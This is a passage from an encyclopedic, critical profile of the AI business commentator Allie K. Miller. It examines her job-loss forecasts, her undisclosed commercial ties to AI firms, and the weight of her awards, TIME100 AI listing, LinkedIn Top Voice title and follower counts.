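In May 2024, Miller questioned the popular saying that AI won't take your job but a person using AI will. She thought it was true only in the near term. In *Will your job be replaced by AI?* (2024), she wrote that anyone who repeats it should have to say which jobs, regions and levels of experience it covers, and for how long.

She expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, but only after 30 to 50 years of confusion and instability. She estimated that in the near term it would affect 10 to 25 percent of the world's workers, or 350 million to 875 million people based on her figure of about 3.5 billion employed. "Affect" could include people whose jobs improve. Her main reference point was a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eliminate or diminish 300 million jobs by 2030, which is less than 9 percent of workers. She did not explain why her own range was higher.

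Miller is more careful about junior staff. She argues that companies give routine work to beginners because they are cheap to employ, and that beginners learn the business by doing it. If AI takes over that work, new graduates lose their way in. By the end of 2025, she was predicting that job losses from AI would hit Generation Z hardest and push many of them into freelancing, though she put this forecast in a group she called "pure speculation". She cited unemployment of 10.8 percent among Americans aged 16 to 24, against 4.3 percent overall. Young people had higher unemployment long before AI, so the gap alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

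She advised worried workers to use AI every day. To show what they stood to gain, she cited a startup chief executive who would rather hire one engineer who knew AI than five who didn't, and an OpenAI case study in which Moderna, with almost 6,000 employees, was said to operate like a company of 100,000. She derived a "5-16x productivity gain" from these examples, though neither is a measurement. The first is one employer's preference, and the second comes from a company promoting its own product.

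### Responsible use, safety and regulation

Miller usually makes a business case for human oversight. At ScaleUp:AI, she said that none of the gains mattered "if you lost trust with your customers", or with vendors and shareholders. This reasoning gives a company good reason to prevent mistakes that customers notice, but less reason to prevent harm to people who will never buy from it.

At the end of 2025, Miller wrote that she would not buy an AI toy for a child because she had heard too many stories of loose safeguards, and she predicted a major lawsuit against a toy company. She raised questions about consent and privacy when several people share one AI memory, and admitted that collecting more offline data for AI could be "creepy". She also expected people outside the technology industry to start asking whether AI models deserve care.

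In her main talks and newsletters from 2024 and 2025, Miller says little about regulation. She writes on her website that she advises on global AI public policy, and in her profile that she has "shaped national AI strategies", but names no governments or recommendations. She also does not say whether she thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In the 2024 newsletter, she wrote that "is AI going to kill us all?" was tied with jobs as the question she heard most, but she went on to answer the question about jobs.

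### Whether adoption pays

The best argument against Miller's sense of urgency is that most companies spending money on AI have little to show for it. The consultancy BCG surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets for a report published in early 2026. According to the newsletter The 5-Minute AI Decision, 94 percent of chief executives planned to keep investing but only 15 percent were "winning", a figure that depends heavily on how winning is defined. The newsletter also covered a survey of 1,488 workers by BCG and the University of California, Riverside, under the headline that AI productivity had "hit a wall".

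Miller has not answered these surveys directly, but she has an explanation for poor returns. She thinks companies count licences and users when they should count results, such as answering customers 40 percent faster or launching a business line in four months instead of 12. She wrote that a company whose 40,000 employees all use AI to rewrite emails is wasting millions of dollars. She also says too many companies start with the technology and forget that "this is a people change".

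She may well be right, since people who use AI only to polish emails are unlikely to transform a company. But her explanation is hard to disprove, because she can always say that a company with poor results did not go far enough. A fair test would compare companies that reorganised their work around AI with similar ones that only bought a few tools. Her published examples don't include such a comparison.

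### Her commercial interests

In the 2024 newsletter on jobs, Miller advised readers to consider the incentives of people who make claims about AI. Her own are easy to see, since she sells advice on adopting AI, invests in companies that make it, and invites offers of "brand partnerships" in her profile. Her client list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies whose products she discusses most. The same newsletter ended with an advertisement for her executive course, which had two days of enrolment left.

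In her predictions for 2026, Miller called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the breakout AI product of 2025 and named an Anthropic model as her favorite. She cited figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures showing that Anthropic's share of the business market had risen from 24 to 40 percent in a year. She mentioned talking to people at Anthropic but did not say that she lists the company as a client or that Menlo is an investor in it, both of which would matter to a reader choosing between AI products.

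None of this shows that a client influenced her opinion. Many programmers shared her enthusiasm for Claude Code, and she also criticised it, calling it "ugly for non-developers to use". She complained that Claude cut off long conversations too soon and said she used Google's Gemini for very long documents. Her contacts at the AI companies may also help her see where products are heading.

Readers can check her claims about a product's features by trying the product. Her claims about how much a company will gain from AI or lose by waiting are harder to check and more closely tied to what she sells, so they need evidence from someone who isn't selling AI or advice about it. Her warnings about unreliable agents and AI toys deserve more trust than most of her commentary because she has nothing obvious to gain from them.

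## Awards, rankings and the size of her audience

In August 2025, TIME magazine named Miller one of the 100 most influential people in AI. This is her most important honour and the first she mentions on her website. Her other honours are mostly for communicating about AI or promoting women in technology.

### The TIME list

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) includes Miller in the leaders category as chief executive of Open Machine, with a profile by the reporter Aimee Groth. TIME began publishing the list, called the TIME100 AI, in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The other categories are innovators, shapers and thinkers.

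TIME's staff choose the names. According to the press release for the 2025 list, TIME's editors and reporters spent months researching candidates and asked industry leaders and dozens of experts for recommendations (TIME, 2025). The release does not include scores or identify who recommended whom. The staff also reviewed the year's main AI stories, according to UVA Darden (2025), the business school of the economist Anton Korinek, another person on the list. For the previous edition, TIME (2024) also consulted people from its first list.

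This makes the list better evidence than a speaker agency's biography, because journalists with no stake in Miller's business chose to include her. But the method favors people the industry already knows. The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, argued that a list built partly on recommendations from established figures also measures "who the field would like to see recognized". Miller is well placed to be recommended because she speaks at industry events and has several large AI companies as clients, though there is no evidence that any client recommended her.

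Her place among the leaders is unusual. Most of the 24 people in the group ran companies that make AI models, chips or robots, or that own large online platforms. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Andy Jassy of Amazon. In a letter introducing the list, TIME (2025) called the spending on AI "a historic deployment of capital" and said that many of the people joining the list were deciding how to spend it. Miller advises people who make such decisions, but she doesn't control a comparable budget. Within the group, Ravi Kumar S probably had the most similar work to hers, since his company, Cognizant, helps other businesses use technology, though it is vastly larger than Open Machine.

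"Influential" can mean quite different things on the same list. The State of AI compared two people from the 2026 edition, Liang Mong Song, whose decisions at the chipmaker SMIC limit what China can manufacture, and Paris Hilton, who is included because so many people hear what she says about AI. Miller has a large audience and also advises companies directly, but her audience is much easier to confirm than her advisory work.

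The list is also part of TIME's events business. Cognizant and the chipmaker Qualcomm helped sponsor a dinner connected with the 2025 list, which included both companies' chief executives in its leaders group. That looks awkward, though The State of AI found no sign that sponsors influenced the selection for the 2026 list, which had a similar arrangement. TIME did not name Open Machine among its sponsors in 2025.

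Miller lost her place among the leaders in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), and she is not among that year's innovators either. Her absence is weak evidence that her influence has fallen, because only Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic returned from the 2025 group of 24 leaders. In *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Jacobs (2026), presented the edition as "the best new additions" to its community of AI leaders. Gizmodo's *Guess Who Didn’t Make TIME’s Top 100 People in AI List?* pointed out that even Huang, whose company supplies many of the chips that train and run AI models, was missing.

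### LinkedIn Top Voice

The meaning of LinkedIn's Top Voice title depends on the year a member received it. In the 2010s, LinkedIn published annual lists of members whose posts it wanted to promote. Its editors chose them by considering comments, shares, follower growth and the quality of the writing. LinkedIn later merged the lists with its invitation-only program for well-known contributors, and the title became a blue badge on a member's profile.

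In 2023, LinkedIn also began awarding gold "Community Top Voice" badges to people who commented on articles that AI had started. Far more members could earn one, and some posted mainly to get it. LinkedIn dropped the gold badges in 2024. Someone who calls themselves a Top Voice might mean that editors put them on a yearly list, that LinkedIn invited them into a small program, or that they commented often enough to earn a gold badge.

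On her website, Allie K. Miller claims the Top Voice title for "Technology and AI 2019–2023". Older biographies list only 2019 and 2020. The 2019 title has the best support, because Miller's page on the IF/THEN exhibit website, written while she worked at Amazon, names her as a Top Voice for technology that year. The only support for 2021 to 2023 is her own claim.

The longer range, "2019–2023", may still be right, because a member could hold the title from one year to the next once it became a badge. The range could describe two annual lists followed by a continuing badge, but it is not evidence of five separate wins. The older biographies show, at most, that LinkedIn chose her in 2019 and 2020.

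The early lists are a fair sign that Miller could explain technology in posts that people wanted to read and discuss. She was good at this before she left Amazon, and it later helped her sell courses and talks. But LinkedIn rewarded people who made its site more interesting, and its editors did not test whether the winners' technical claims or business advice were correct.

### The AIconics award and its Forbes label

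Miller's website lists her as the AIconics "AI Innovator of the Year" for 2019. The AIconics were trade awards connected with the AI Summit, a series of business conferences. The organisers advertised them as independently judged. Trade awards usually consider only people who were entered or nominated that year, so winning one is a smaller achievement than being chosen from everyone in the field.

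The exhibit page instead calls her "Forbes AI Innovator of the Year". This is almost certainly the same prize credited to the wrong organisation, since the title matches and the page dates from her time at Amazon, when the award would have been recent. If it had come from Forbes, Miller would have no obvious reason to credit a less famous organisation. Her website mentions Forbes only as one of the publications that have featured her views on AI.

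The mistake probably happened when someone shortened her biography and joined the award to the name of the magazine. It could also have come from an article on the Forbes website that mentioned the prize. "Forbes" makes the award sound more prestigious to a general reader, but the award should be cited under the AIconics name.

The judges' reasons are less clear. Miller left IBM for AWS in 2019, so they might have been rewarding her work at either company, or her talks and writing. Neither her website nor the exhibit page names a product or project. The award shows that people in the industry knew her and thought highly of her by 2019, but not whether the claims about what she built at IBM are true.

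### IF/THEN and Girls of the Future

Miller describes herself on her website as a "national ambassador" for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*. The title comes from the IF/THEN Ambassadors program and does not mean that she represents the whole society. AAAS ran the program with money from Lyda Hill Philanthropies. In 2019, AAAS selected 125 women working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to act as role models for girls, especially those in middle school.

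The name comes from the program's motto, that if we support a woman in these fields, then she can change the world. Its organisers wanted girls to see women doing a wide variety of scientific jobs, so they chose people from business and entertainment as well as laboratories. Miller suits that purpose because she came to AI from psychology and marketing, and a girl who enjoys those subjects might not think of AI as a possible career. She was chosen as a professional and a communicator, so she did not need to have published research.

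The program's best-known result was an exhibit of more than 120 life-size, bright orange, 3D-printed statues of the ambassadors. It opened in Dallas in 2021 and went to the Smithsonian museums in Washington the following year. Miller's entry on the exhibit's website is marked "Featured in Pegasus Park", which suggests that her statue stood for a time at that business and biotechnology campus in Dallas.

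Miller also co-founded Girls of the Future, an initiative for girls interested in science and technology. She leaves it out of the biography on her website, although she includes several minor influencer rankings. The initiative may no longer be active, or it may just matter less to the companies she hopes will hire her.

Miller argues for diversity in AI on both practical and moral grounds. In a LinkedIn article quoted on the exhibit page, she wrote that "everyone should be in the conversation" about AI. She called diversity critical to the technology's success and to fighting bias, and said AI should build a better future for everyone, "not just the people at the table today".

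The history of IBM's face analysis gives her argument some support. Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades study, began looking into the problem after face-detection software failed to find her own face. A developer whose face the software handled well could easily have missed the problem. But a more varied team is only part of the solution. A company also has to test its product on different groups, delay the launch if the results are bad, and give its staff enough authority to insist on both. IBM's use of Flickr photographs also showed that a company can pursue diversity in a way that harms the people it wants to include.

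### Other lists

Miller's website lists about ten more honours. Two come from organisations with reputations to protect. One is the Wharton School's "10 under 10", which recognises the school's own recent graduates. The other is a place among the top 100 trailblazers chosen by Adweek, which covers advertising and marketing, the industry where she started. PRWeek, which covers public relations, included her in its Dashboard 25 in 2025, according to the references in a copy of her Wikipedia article. All three honours fit someone who is good at explaining AI to business people.

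In its July 2026 issue, AI Magazine ranked Miller first among its top ten AI influencers. Her entry gives no score or comparison with the other nine, and much of it follows her website, including the order of the five publications that have featured her. The magazine softened one claim, writing that she "played a key role in scaling" the AWS business, where her website says she "launched and built" it. The ranking shows the magazine considers her prominent, but the entry contains little sign of independent research.

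Several of the remaining lists rank speakers or influencers. One, from the technology site ReadWrite, is an April 2020 article for event organisers called *Top AI Speakers to Have at Your Event*. Such lists help organisers find a good speaker, but they often draw on the same biographies and follower counts, so they are not independent assessments of her expertise.

### Nearly two million followers

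Miller says she has "nearly 2 million followers". AI Magazine gives the same figure for all "her platforms", but doesn't name them or give a number for each. LinkedIn probably accounts for the largest share, since she became known there and writes mostly about work.

A combined follower total can count the same person more than once. Suppose someone has 1.5 million followers on one site and 400,000 on another, for a total of 1.9 million. If everyone in the smaller group is also in the larger one, the audience is only 1.5 million people. Some accounts will also be inactive or fake, as with any following this large, and followers may not see a particular post because the sites decide what to show each user.

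Even after generous deductions from the follower count, hundreds of thousands of people must have chosen to follow Miller, and very few consultants have an audience like that. The audience lets her advertise a course or a newsletter at almost no cost, and it gives AI companies a reason to want her to try their products. The follower count doesn't show how many followers are executives, how many act on her advice, or whether the advice works.

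Miller's talks reach fewer people but hold their attention for longer. According to her website, she has given more than 200, to audiences including the United Nations, the European Commission, Harvard and the investment firm Sequoia. If 500 people attended each one, which is a generous guess, the total would be 100,000, about a twentieth of her online following.

Miller also calls herself "the most followed voice on AI business", but whether she is depends on how narrowly she defines the category. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg run AI businesses, often talk about them and have many times more followers. She presumably means people known mainly for explaining AI to companies. Andrew Ng is a strong rival even in that group. He is a computer scientist with well over two million followers who teaches *AI for Everyone*, a popular course for non-technical staff. Ng is also known for his research, so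 Miller could reasonably put him in a different category. Without a published comparison, it is safer to call her one of the most followed people writing about AI for a business audience.
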